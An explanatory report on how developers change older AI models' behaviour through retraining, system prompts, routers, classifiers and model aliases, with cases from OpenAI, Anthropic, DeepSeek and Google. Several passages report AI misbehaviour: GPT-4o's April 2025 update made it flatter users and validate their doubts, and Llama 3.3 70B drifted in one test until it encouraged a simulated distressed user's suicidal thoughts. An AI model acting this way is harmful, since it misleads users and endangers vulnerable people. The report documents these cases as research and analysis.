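# Does safety tuning change the behaviour and personality of earlier AI models?

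## What does it mean for an earlier version of a model to change?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build these models and offer them through chat apps such as ChatGPT and Claude. When a company releases a new model, the older one often remains available for some months alongside its successor. Developers also keep adjusting how their models handle harmful, sensitive or risky requests, and users who stay with an older model often say that it has started to sound like the newer one. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as "the model". A chain of components produces each reply in a chat app, and the developer can change any of them without changing the model's name in the app.

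### Weights, training and persona

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets them in two phases. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the first, pretraining, as learning to predict how documents such as books, news articles, computer code and forum threads continue. To predict a forum thread well, the model needs some representation of the people in it, including their aims, temperaments and ways of writing. A pretrained model can therefore continue text in many voices and is not yet tied to any one of them.

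Post-training narrows the range of a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The company first trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies to a prompt, a scoring process rates them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The rating combines several signals, including whether the reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The mix of signals shapes the model's final behaviour, and OpenAI says the mix is difficult to choose.

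Safety tuning is further training meant to change how a model handles harmful, sensitive or risky requests. It uses the same tools as other training. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude for conversations about suicide and self-harm by rewarding appropriate replies. It decides what is appropriate based partly on people's feedback and partly on data it generated from its own thinking about Claude's ideal character, so the same training run draws on ideas about both safety and character.

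"Persona" is a looser word. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) criticises researchers for using it vaguely and defines it as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone may write stiffly at work and casually to friends and still have a single persona, because persona and situation together predict behaviour. A model's persona is the stable pattern of tone, values and manner that it shows across conversations. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) treats both surface behaviour and apparent values as part of persona, and reports that developers deliberately shape it during post-training. On this definition, a model that is gentle with a grieving user and terse with a programmer has not changed its persona. Its persona may have changed if it used to answer the grieving user gently and now answers the same message, in the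 same circumstances, with a list of phone numbers.

Researchers can study whether an older model has changed without settling what, if anything, lies behind the persona, because they can measure patterns in the model's output. Marks and colleagues describe two opposed views of what lies behind it and leave open which is right. In one, the underlying model has some agency of its own and wears the assistant as a mask. In the other, it resembles a simulation engine that runs a character and has no goals beyond the simulation.

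### One message through a served system

Suppose a user types into a chat app, "My brother died six months ago and I can't see the point of anything." The reply depends on the whole served system, meaning everything from the app to the software that runs the model.

The app first combines the new message with the earlier turns of the conversation, the user's settings for tone, and sometimes material from older chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one such addition, called safety summaries. A specially trained model writes these short factual notes on earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them only where there is a serious safety concern. A developer can change the reply by changing what the app includes.

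The package also contains a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the prompt in the Claude apps provides information such as the current date and encourages certain formatting, and that the company updates it periodically. The prompt also includes guidance on handling sensitive conversations with care. Editing the system prompt is a fast way to change how a model behaves. When an update to GPT-4o went wrong in April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to soften the effects. It began restoring the previous version of the model the next day, which took around 24 hours.

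Then a router, software that decides which model answers a message, may choose the model that receives the package. Its choice can depend on how hard the question looks, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that ChatGPT has also routed messages showing acute distress to a different kind of model. The bereaved user might have picked one model from the menu and be reading a reply from another.

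The model that receives the input uses its weights to calculate a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The serving software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The developer can replace the weights, or keep them and change the software around them, for instance how it draws words or how much the model reasons before it answers.

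Finally, classifiers are smaller models that flag or block requests or replies. Anthropic uses one to scan active conversations in the Claude app for signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and when it detects them, the app shows a banner with helplines. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the banner comes from a detection system separate from Claude and, once shown, doesn't reappear for about two hours. A user who sends the same sentence twice in an evening may therefore see the banner only once, and could easily think the model had become more cautious and then relaxed.

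Developers deliberately combine these safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth. A company that decides to treat distressed users more carefully may therefore make changes at several of these stages, and only some of those changes involve the model's weights.

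*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), which scores how well companies disclose such changes, divides them into three layers. The model layer covers changes to the weights. The system layer covers changes to prompts, classifiers, routing and the like, which leave the weights as they were. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chat app and its interface for programmers, and switches between models in the middle of a session. An update at any layer is "silent" if the company does not publicly tie the change in behaviour to a named version and a date.

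### Chat apps, programmers' interfaces and model names

The interface for programmers, or API, lets software send text to a model by name and receive the reply without going through a chat app. The programmer supplies the instructions, and Anthropic's periodic changes to the system prompt in its apps do not apply to the API. A model can also be retired from the app and the API on different dates. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but made no change to the API that day. A researcher who queries an older model through the API can therefore find it unchanged, even though people who use the app are right that theirs behaves differently.

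Even the API does not give users direct access to a model's weights. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model ID stay fixed, but says that the surrounding infrastructure can change, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic. Anthropic says that if a stable model starts to behave unexpectedly, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

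Which model a user or programmer gets also depends on the kind of name they choose. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually with a date or version number in its name. An alias is a name that the developer can point to a different snapshot at any time. For example, according to OpenAI's *Chat Latest*, the name chat-latest stands for whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to the snapshot behind it on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. The form of a name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same form, is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic changed its convention between the two and describes the resulting confusion as common.

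Chat app menus also contain aliases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the menu entry "Latest" switches to GPT-6.2 as that model becomes available, but a user who explicitly picked GPT-5.6 Sol stays on GPT-5.6.

### Four situations that look alike

Someone who notices that an older model "feels different" could be seeing any of four things.

An earlier model may have changed because its developer replaced its weights but kept its name, which is called an in-place update. GPT-4o is the best-documented case. By May 2025, a year after launching it in ChatGPT, OpenAI had released five major updates to it, all involving new post-training and focused on personality and helpfulness. The update it finished rolling out on April 25, 2025 made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI had expected the difference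 to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Someone who used GPT-4o every day that week got the old weights, then the new weights, then the new weights with an altered system prompt, and then the earlier version again.

A model's behaviour can also change when its weights stay the same but the system around them changes. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality "more conversational" and labelled the change a system prompt update. Users of the app would have noticed a new tone even though nobody had retrained the model. Three weeks later, in February, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant again, this time in the API as well as in ChatGPT, and promised a more measured and grounded tone. OpenAI did not say in the release note whether the weights were new. To users, both updates look like a change in tone under the same model name.

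A third possibility is that the old name, or the old conversation, now leads to a different model. Abraham and Bucknall trace the API name deepseek-chat, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. In ChatGPT, the same thing can happen within a single conversation. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models on March 11, 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Pro. This closely resembles an in-place update, because both put new weights behind an old name. The difference is whether the developer has revised a model or substituted one that it released under another name, and outsiders mostly depend on the developer to say which.

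Finally, the model may not have changed. The software draws each word at random from the model's probabilities, so the same message can produce a warm reply on Monday and a stiff one on Tuesday. Programmers can often limit this by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours likely words, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not accept custom values. Abraham and Bucknall caution that a low temperature reduces variation within one snapshot but does not guarantee that the same snapshot is still in service.

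A conversation's history affects a model's behaviour at least as much as chance does. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three openly available models to play 275 different characters and recorded the models' internal activity for each. This activity varied most along a line from roles close to the usual assistant, such as consultant and reviewer, to roles such as ghost and bard. The researchers could then track a model's position on that line during a conversation. Coding and how-to questions kept it near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and pressure to reflect on its own workings moved it away. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts, although its weights had not changed.

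Anthropic's tests also found a difference between short and long conversations. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 56% of longer, multi-turn scenarios. The two tests used different prompts, so the gap cannot be attributed to length alone. Still, a user who judges a model by its first reply one day and its fortieth the next is seeing quite different behaviour. With safety summaries, the model's replies can even depend on another conversation, which the user cannot see in the current one.

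### Three questions for the evidence

Any claim that safety tuning has changed an older model depends on three questions, each of which has to be answered separately.

To show that a model has changed, testers need to send the same messages repeatedly under matched conditions, before and after the suspected change, and record the model name and interface they used. A few striking replies are not enough, because replies also depend heavily on chance and conversation history.

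Developers sometimes say that they updated a model for safety reasons. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant under its existing name and explained that it had trained the model to recognise and respond better to signs of distress. Often, a model's behaviour changes for reasons unrelated to safety. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, kept both names, and advised customers who send images to run their evaluations again.

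To test whether an older model has moved towards its successor, we have to compare its earlier and later versions with the successor, because the older model can change its tone without becoming more like the newer one. The comparison has to use a fixed version of the successor, since its developer may be revising it during the same months. The test also has to rule out the GPT-5.1 case, in which the old thread sounds like the successor because the successor is writing the replies.

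## Do developers retrain older models to match newer ones?

Developers do retrain models that people already use, sometimes for safety. In the cases they have documented, the model was still the newest of its kind that the company offered. Evidence that developers retrain models after releasing their successors is much harder to find. Retraining the newest model can't be an attempt to match a successor that users haven't seen yet, although developers may later use the same training methods on that successor.

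Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own release notes and changelogs. These are good evidence for the changes they list, but they may leave out others.

### How OpenAI updates its current models

OpenAI calls its regular revisions of the models in ChatGPT "mainline updates". It often tests many small adjustments to the training process separately, combines them in a single model, and then evaluates that model for launch. In spring 2025 the evaluation had four parts. Automated tests covered the model's personality as well as its skill at maths, coding and chat. Staff who design model behaviour had long conversations with it, which they informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests, which could block a launch, concentrated on harm by malicious users but also covered high-stakes questions about suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B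 test, which compares two versions by how users rate them and how much they use each one.

These updates could noticeably change GPT-4o's manner. In August 2024, OpenAI announced a version that users tended to prefer, but said it could not yet describe exactly how the replies differed. An update in January 2025 moved the model's training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024 and made it use more emoji. Another in March made its replies slightly more concise, with fewer emoji. OpenAI did not give safety or a newer model as the reason for these changes.

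OpenAI also put the March version into its API, under the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, and planned to bring the improvements to a dated model some weeks later. Everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT got the new version that day, but programmers using an existing dated snapshot did not.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic shows that even developers find it hard to predict the effects of retraining. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so this reward could teach the model to agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together also weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

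OpenAI's launch process included no specific test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The automated tests generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the model. The A/B test was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about the change in its tone and style. OpenAI relied on the automated and A/B test results instead of these impressions.

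After restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, OpenAI made personality, along with hallucination and deception, a possible reason to block a launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. OpenAI counted sycophancy as a safety concern because it can affect users' mental health, encourage emotional over-reliance and lead to risky behaviour. Returning GPT-4o to its earlier version and personality was therefore partly a safety measure.

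In a smaller, opposite case from June 2025, a change of style led to a safety problem. OpenAI deployed a new snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, to improve the length of its replies. It withdrew the snapshot in less than a week because automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags.

### GPT-5 Instant before and after a safety update

OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, is the clearest documented case of a developer safety-tuning a model without changing its product name. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update to improve the model's replies to people in distress.

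OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 15 version of GPT-5 with the one OpenAI launched on October 3. Another language model graded the replies, and each safety score is the share of replies with no content that OpenAI's policies disallow.

| Test | August 15 | October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.507 | 0.976 |
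| Self-harm, stated intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Exploitative sexual content | 0.785 | 0.910 |
| Non-violent illicit activity | 0.720 | 0.800 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

The two largest gains are on tests that OpenAI created for this update around cases its existing models handled badly, so the August version of GPT-5 Instant was bound to score poorly. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so the August score of 0.273 doesn't mean that the model mishandled almost three-quarters of all conversations about mental health. But both versions took the same tests, and the large difference between their scores reflects more than a minor adjustment.

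OpenAI also reports that the update reduced replies falling short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80%. In the table, failures fell by about 90% on the mental health test and about 95% on the emotional reliance test, but by a little under half on the two self-harm tests. The 65 to 80% range must therefore come from other measurements, which the addendum does not identify.

Scores also changed on subjects that OpenAI had not set out to improve. The October version produced less disallowed sexual content and gave less help with non-violent crime. It was also slightly better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) in all four categories that OpenAI tested. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, its accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44 and its rate of invented answers rose from 0.49 to 0.52. We can't tell from these figures whether the training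 on distress caused the other changes, because OpenAI does not list everything else that differed between the two versions.

None of the tests measured tone. OpenAI told users that the updated model would still use language that feels "supportive and grounding", but it published no score for warmth, formality or length. A user who found GPT-5 Instant colder in October than in August could not have checked that impression against OpenAI's numbers. The update was otherwise unusually well documented, but the lack of tone data is the main gap in the evidence on personality.

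OpenAI reported that, after the update, GPT-5 Instant performed as well on sensitive conversations as GPT-5 Thinking, the slower reasoning model released alongside it. The update thus brought one model up to the standard of another, but both were current models, and the comparison covered only these conversations.

### ChatGPT's moving alias

OpenAI has kept revising its Instant models, mostly to change their style. It updated GPT-5.3 Instant on March 16, 2026, less than two weeks after releasing it, to remove teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". On May 28 it updated GPT-5.5 Instant to make its responses more natural, with fewer bullet points. As with the February update to GPT-5.2 Instant, OpenAI didn't specify in the release notes whether it had changed the weights.

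According to OpenAI's changelog for programmers, the company also updated the API alias that follows ChatGPT's Instant model on the day of each of the three updates. Editing the app's system prompt would not have required a new model in the API, so OpenAI had probably produced a new snapshot each time. OpenAI can say when only the serving software has changed, as it did in February 2026, when it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in the API and stated that the weights were unchanged.

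The alias has become less stable over time. In early 2026 it included a version number, as in gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest, which showed the model's generation. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced chat-latest, without a version number, which at first referred to the newest Instant model in ChatGPT. By August it referred to the newest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers, and by October OpenAI's description also included Business and Enterprise customers.

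OpenAI recommends that companies build products on a named model and use the chat-latest alias to try recent improvements. The alias is nearly useless for research on older models unless the researcher records the date of every test. Someone who sent the same prompts to chat-latest in June and October could easily attribute the difference in responses to safety tuning of one model, when the alias had switched to a different model between the tests.

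### Old names at DeepSeek and Google

DeepSeek has reused model names across generations for longer than OpenAI has. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the name deepseek-chat pointed to V2-0517 in May 2024, V2-0628 in June, V2.5 in September, and V2.5-1210 and V3, released sixteen days apart, in December. In 2025 it moved to V3-0324 in March, V3.1 in August, V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp within a week of each other in September, and V3.2 in December. Abraham and Bucknall counted these ten releases in nineteen months. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name to an eleventh model, V4-Flash, and scheduled the name for retirement on July 24.

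Some of these steps revised an existing model and others replaced it with a new generation, but DeepSeek did not give safety as a reason for any of them. It mostly reported gains in coding, reasoning and following instructions, though the June 2024 version was also much better at role-play, and the Terminus version mixed Chinese and English less often.

DeepSeek's March 2025 update to V3 is the closest documented example of a developer making an existing model sound like a newer one. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Among the update's improvements to Chinese writing, it listed a style "aligned with the R1 writing style". However, DeepSeek offered R1 alongside V3 under a separate name and did not present it as V3's replacement. The change also concerned writing quality and had no stated connection with safety. Still, it shows that a developer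 can deliberately carry a newer model's style over to an older one and release the result under the old name.

DeepSeek has also been unusually clear about retraining. In July 2026 it replaced the preview version of V4-Flash without changing the API name, and explained that the new version had the same architecture and size and was "only re-post-trained". The models in its app and on its website did not change. Six weeks later it retired V4-Flash and temporarily routed the old API name to its replacement, V4.1-Flash.

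Google offers some model names that it openly says will point to different models over time. Abraham and Bucknall note that its cloud documentation describes an automatically updated alias that always points to the latest stable model. Aliases in its separate Gemini API can point to less stable versions, and in January 2026 Google switched gemini-pro-latest and gemini-flash-latest to preview models.

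In 2025 Google also redirected a model name that contained a date. It released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 in early April. On May 6 it released a new preview, 05-06, and made the old name point to it. Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, presented this as a convenience because developers would get the improved model without having to do anything. On June 26 Google redirected both names to the stable version, gemini-2.5-pro, so the 03-25 name had pointed to three different versions in less than three months.

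Many programmers had taken the date in the model's name as a promise that the model would not change. In a forum thread titled *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, they complained of weaker reasoning, a different tone, and prompts that no longer worked. One said that the new version was turning away rape victims, which would be a serious change in safety behaviour, though nobody in the thread offered a controlled comparison. Another had requested 03-25 and posted the API's response, which listed 05-06 as the model, so anyone who checked that field could see the switch. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, also objected to a dated name suddenly pointing to a new model.

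Google's defenders in the thread replied that the company had always warned that preview models could change without notice. This is a fair defence of Google's right to change the model, but it is less help to the researchers and benchmark maintainers who needed the March version to check or correct their earlier results and could no longer get it.

Google now also redirects requests for finished models to newer ones. On October 8, 2026, it began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, and requests for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash. It had released Gemini 3.7 Flash less than two months earlier. A program that still requests 3.7 now gets its replies from 3.8, so they can sound like 3.8 without any retraining of 3.7.

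### Anthropic's fixed model IDs

Anthropic has the firmest stated policy against changing older models. It says that it does not change the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, and that any improved version gets a new ID. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic made a similar commitment about dated snapshots and added that snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform. The commitment did not cover aliases ending in "latest", such as claude-3-7-sonnet-latest, which Anthropic also offered at the time.

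If Anthropic keeps this promise, a programmer who uses a fixed ID should never receive a safety-tuned revision of an old Claude model. The promise covers the IDs that programmers use, so it may not apply to the Claude app. Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic to keep it. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets outsiders check whether the model it serves is the one it evaluated.

### The evidence on superseded models

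There is no known public case of a developer retraining a superseded, dated snapshot to match its successor. The release notes and changelogs of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek describe none, nor does Abraham and Bucknall's survey of nine developers.

GPT-4o provides the best test of this claim. OpenAI withdrew it when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, then restored it for paying users who asked for more time and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. During those months, GPT-4o still had a devoted following, and OpenAI was training GPT-5 Instant to handle distress better. This gave OpenAI an obvious occasion to retrain the older model for safety too.

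Yet OpenAI listed no retraining of GPT-4o in that period. The last change it listed for the model, in May 2025, was to the instructions for generating images. From October, if a conversation showed acute distress and the user had selected a non-reasoning model, OpenAI's router would have GPT-5 Instant answer instead. This applied to GPT-4o, so a distressed person who had chosen it could receive replies from its successor while GPT-4o's weights stayed the same.

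The absence of a public case is weaker evidence against retraining because developers report changes to existing models unevenly. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of the nine developers publish release notes, but fewer than half document how particular versions change in behaviour, and only two explicitly mark changes relevant to safety. A developer could therefore retrain an old model for safety without mentioning it publicly.

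Monitoring from outside a company can show that a model's output has changed, but it can't by itself show that retraining caused the change, or that the developer intended to match a newer model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints, the individual addresses at which companies serve models. When the researchers asked some of the companies what had happened, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

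Developers retrain current models openly and often, and they have occasionally trained one model towards the style or standard of another. They could also retrain superseded models secretly, especially those offered under names that don't guarantee a fixed version. Doing this to a fixed snapshot would contradict what some companies tell their customers, and nobody has yet produced an example.

### Why a developer might leave an old model alone

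Developers have good reasons to retrain older models for safety. A harmful reply does the same damage whether the model is old or new, and the company may be held responsible either way. Publishing better safety results for a newer model can add to the pressure. OpenAI showed that its August model gave disallowed replies in most of the hard mental health cases, while its October model avoided them in most. After that, keeping the August model in service would have been hard to justify.

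Consistency is another reason to retrain older models. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine developers ties its content policy to a particular model version, so old and new models fall under the same rules. Those rules also change. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, four times between September 2025 and August 2026. The revisions included new guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance, and principles for users under 18. Each revision can leave models trained under an earlier version further from the company's current standard.

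However, retraining is expensive and its results are uncertain. A responsible update needs new post-training, automated tests, expert review and a trial with users. In April 2025 OpenAI did all of this and still released a version it had to withdraw. It makes more sense to spend that effort on the model most people use. Updating an old model with few remaining users would benefit far fewer people, and the same staff could be working on its successor.

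Customers often keep using an old model because they want it to stay the same. Companies build and test software around a model's habits, and a safety improvement can break that software as easily as any other change. One developer in the Gemini thread would have preferred the old model to go offline, since a failure is obvious at once while a subtle change can take hours to track down. In September 2026, DeepSeek decided to keep V4 Pro available because users had asked for it, and Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them so that it could keep serving existing applications.

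Retiring an old model avoids most of these difficulties, because the company no longer has to maintain it, defend its behaviour or alter a version it promised to keep fixed. OpenAI retires older models to concentrate on the most helpful ones, according to its *What to expect when models change*, which also warns users that tone and style may change in the transition. For its API, OpenAI gave reliability and a simpler choice of models as its reasons in 2026, according to a forum post titled *Deprecation notice* that passed on an email from the company.

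Developers now retire models so quickly that they can often wait for an older model's retirement instead of retraining it. OpenAI removed GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, about six months after its launch and little more than four months after its safety update. It removed GPT-4o from the app on the same day, though Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could still use it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3 (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026).

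GPT-4o has lasted longer in the API. OpenAI announced that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest, the alias that had followed the ChatGPT version, on February 17, 2026. Other GPT-4o models remained available, and developers are preparing for a shutdown on January 14, 2027. Researchers have only a few weeks left to collect GPT-4o's replies through OpenAI's API and compare them with its successors'.

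## How can an older model behave differently when its weights are unchanged?

The best-documented changes to older models took place in the system around the weights. OpenAI has answered messages meant for GPT-4o with a newer model. Anthropic has revised the instructions its app gives Claude Opus 4, and a faulty upgrade temporarily made the same model worse. Anthropic has also documented other methods that it used on a new model, Claude Fable 5. A developer could use them on an old model just as easily.

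### Routing one message at a time

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a safety router in ChatGPT. When a message touches on a sensitive or emotional topic, the router can pass it to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, even if the user has picked a different model.

Suppose a user selects GPT-4o and gets a pasta recipe from it. She then mentions that she used to cook the dish with her brother, who has died. The router flags this message and sends it to GPT-5, whose reply appears in the same thread, perhaps in a noticeably more careful tone. When she asks how long to boil the pasta, GPT-4o answers again. The conversation it receives now includes GPT-5's reply, so some of GPT-5's manner may carry over into GPT-4o's answers from then on.

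OpenAI had announced this kind of routing on September 2, but for moments of "acute distress". ChatGPT did not notify users when it happened. They found out from telemetry, the technical data that accompanies each reply, which showed that an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety was answering some messages. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) credits the discovery to a thread posted on X on September 27. According to the technology news site The Decoder, other users confirmed the switch and found what appeared to be a second such model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, for requests that might involve something illegal.

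Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He acknowledged the "strong reactions to 4o responses" and explained that the router works message by message and switches models only temporarily. He also said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. However, the model that answers may not be the one that wrote the puzzling reply, because the question is itself a new message.

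Turley described the router as covering "sensitive and emotional topics", which is much broader than acute distress. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that many paying subscribers were angry. They could not turn the routing off, and it was hard to see when a switch had happened. One complained that the menu for choosing a model had become "basically UI theater".

Lex investigated what triggers the router, using 48 exchanges with ChatGPT in which the user had given the model a persona called Nexus. Several of the rerouted messages showed no distress. One expressed mild pleasure to Nexus, and another asked how Nexus's view differed from the underlying language model's. Lex also compared two similar requests. "Distil that last reply for me" went to the ordinary GPT-5, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to gpt-5-chat-safety. Lex concluded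 that any emotional or persona-based message triggers the router.

The evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. All 48 exchanges came from one tester, and a language model, DeepSeek V3.1, parsed the data. Lex selected the rerouted messages and then looked for what they had in common, which can't show how many emotional messages the router didn't reroute. The two requests to distil a reply came at different points in a conversation, and the second added both praise and a name, so the praise, the name or the earlier messages could explain the different results. The tests also used GPT-5's automatic mode rather than GPT-4o. They do show that the router sometimes intervened in harmless, affectionate conversation, which is consistent with Turley's description and hard to reconcile with the September 2 description.

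If GPT-4o seems to have started sounding like GPT-5, routing is the most direct explanation, because GPT-5 may have written some of the replies. Routing also affects the messages in which a change of tone is most likely to hurt. A researcher could easily miss routing by testing GPT-4o with neutral questions, or through the API instead of ChatGPT.

### Revised system prompts

Developers can also change a model's behaviour by editing its system prompt, but outsiders can rarely see these edits. According to Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Anthropic is the only major AI company that publishes the system prompts of its chat apps. Its archive goes back to July 2024 and has dated entries for each model, so readers can check whether Anthropic revised an older model's prompt when a successor came out.

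Anthropic revised the system prompt for Opus 4 on the day it launched Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) describes the new model, released on August 5, 2025, as an upgrade to Opus 4, and its *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4* (2025) contains an Opus 4 prompt with the same date. The revised prompt doesn't mention Opus 4.1. It still lists Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as the whole Claude 4 family and calls Opus 4 the most powerful model for complex challenges.

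In a copy of the archive from autumn 2025, the latest two Opus 4 prompts are almost identical. The Opus 4 prompt is also very close to the one for Opus 4.1. Apart from product details, the main difference is that the Opus 4.1 prompt uses "person" in several places where the Opus 4 prompt uses "human". In both, Anthropic tells Claude to be warm in emotional conversations, avoid opening with praise, point out flaws in dubious theories, and avoid reinforcing beliefs that may be symptoms of mania or psychosis. In the app, the two models therefore had different weights but nearly the same instructions about safety and tone.

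Anthropic may have added many of these instructions to Opus 4 five days before it launched a successor with the same ones. jsynowiec's *Evolution of Claude's System Prompts* dates the instructions on emoji, swearing, dubious theories and mental health to July 31, 2025. An AI agent produced that timeline and jsynowiec did not verify most of it, but the date is consistent with Willison (2026), *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, which records two updates to the Opus 4 prompt. If the date is right, this is the closest case in the archive to an older model's prompt becoming more like its successor's, although Opus 4 was still the current model that week.

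The archive is an imperfect record of the wording. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) gives a prompt dated August 5, 2025, with a section on political topics that is missing from the autumn 2025 copy. There, Anthropic instructs Claude to give the best case for a contested position, follow it with opposing views, and be cautious about sharing its own opinions. Either the section was accidentally left out of the autumn copy, or Anthropic added it later without changing the date. An accidental omission could also explain why the last two Opus 4 prompts look alike, since the missing section may be what Anthropic changed.

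Two versions of the Opus 5 prompt allow a more recent comparison. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the launch version of July 24, 2026, and Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a revision from November 9, when Opus 5.5 was already available. The revision adds a sentence about voice mode to the opening section on products and lists Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 there among the most recent models. These additions change what Claude can tell people about Anthropic's products but should have little effect on its manner.

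Anthropic doesn't always make even this kind of update. The latest entry in its *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) is the launch prompt of May 28, 2026, which describes Opus 4.8 as the newest Claude model. Anthropic released Fable 5 twelve days later.

Successive models can have quite different instructions, and a developer could copy many of the new ones to an older model to make it behave more like its successor. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it greatly expanded the child safety instructions used for Opus 4.6. It also told Claude not to give precise diet or exercise targets to users who show signs of disordered eating, not to press people to continue a conversation, and to keep its answers shorter. It dropped a rule against saying "genuinely", "honestly" or "straightforward". Willison suggests this was probably because the new model no longer overused those words.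 A similar rule returned in September with Fable 5.1. Users who moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 got new weights and new instructions at the same time, so they couldn't tell from the replies which had changed the tone.

### How much the surrounding system matters

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives an idea of how far a model's safety behaviour can shift without retraining. It compares models in the claude.ai app with models in the API with no system prompt. The first two measures below come from single messages in seven languages. The third comes from longer conversations in which another Claude model plays the user.

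| Measure | Setting | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely | API | 96.94% | 97.46% | 97.71% |
| | App | 98.51% | 98.79% | 98.29% |
| Harmless requests refused | API | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.40% |
| | App | 0.49% | 0.49% | 0.91% |
| Child safety conversations handled appropriately | API | 88% | 89% | 92% |
| | App | 96% | 96% | 85% |

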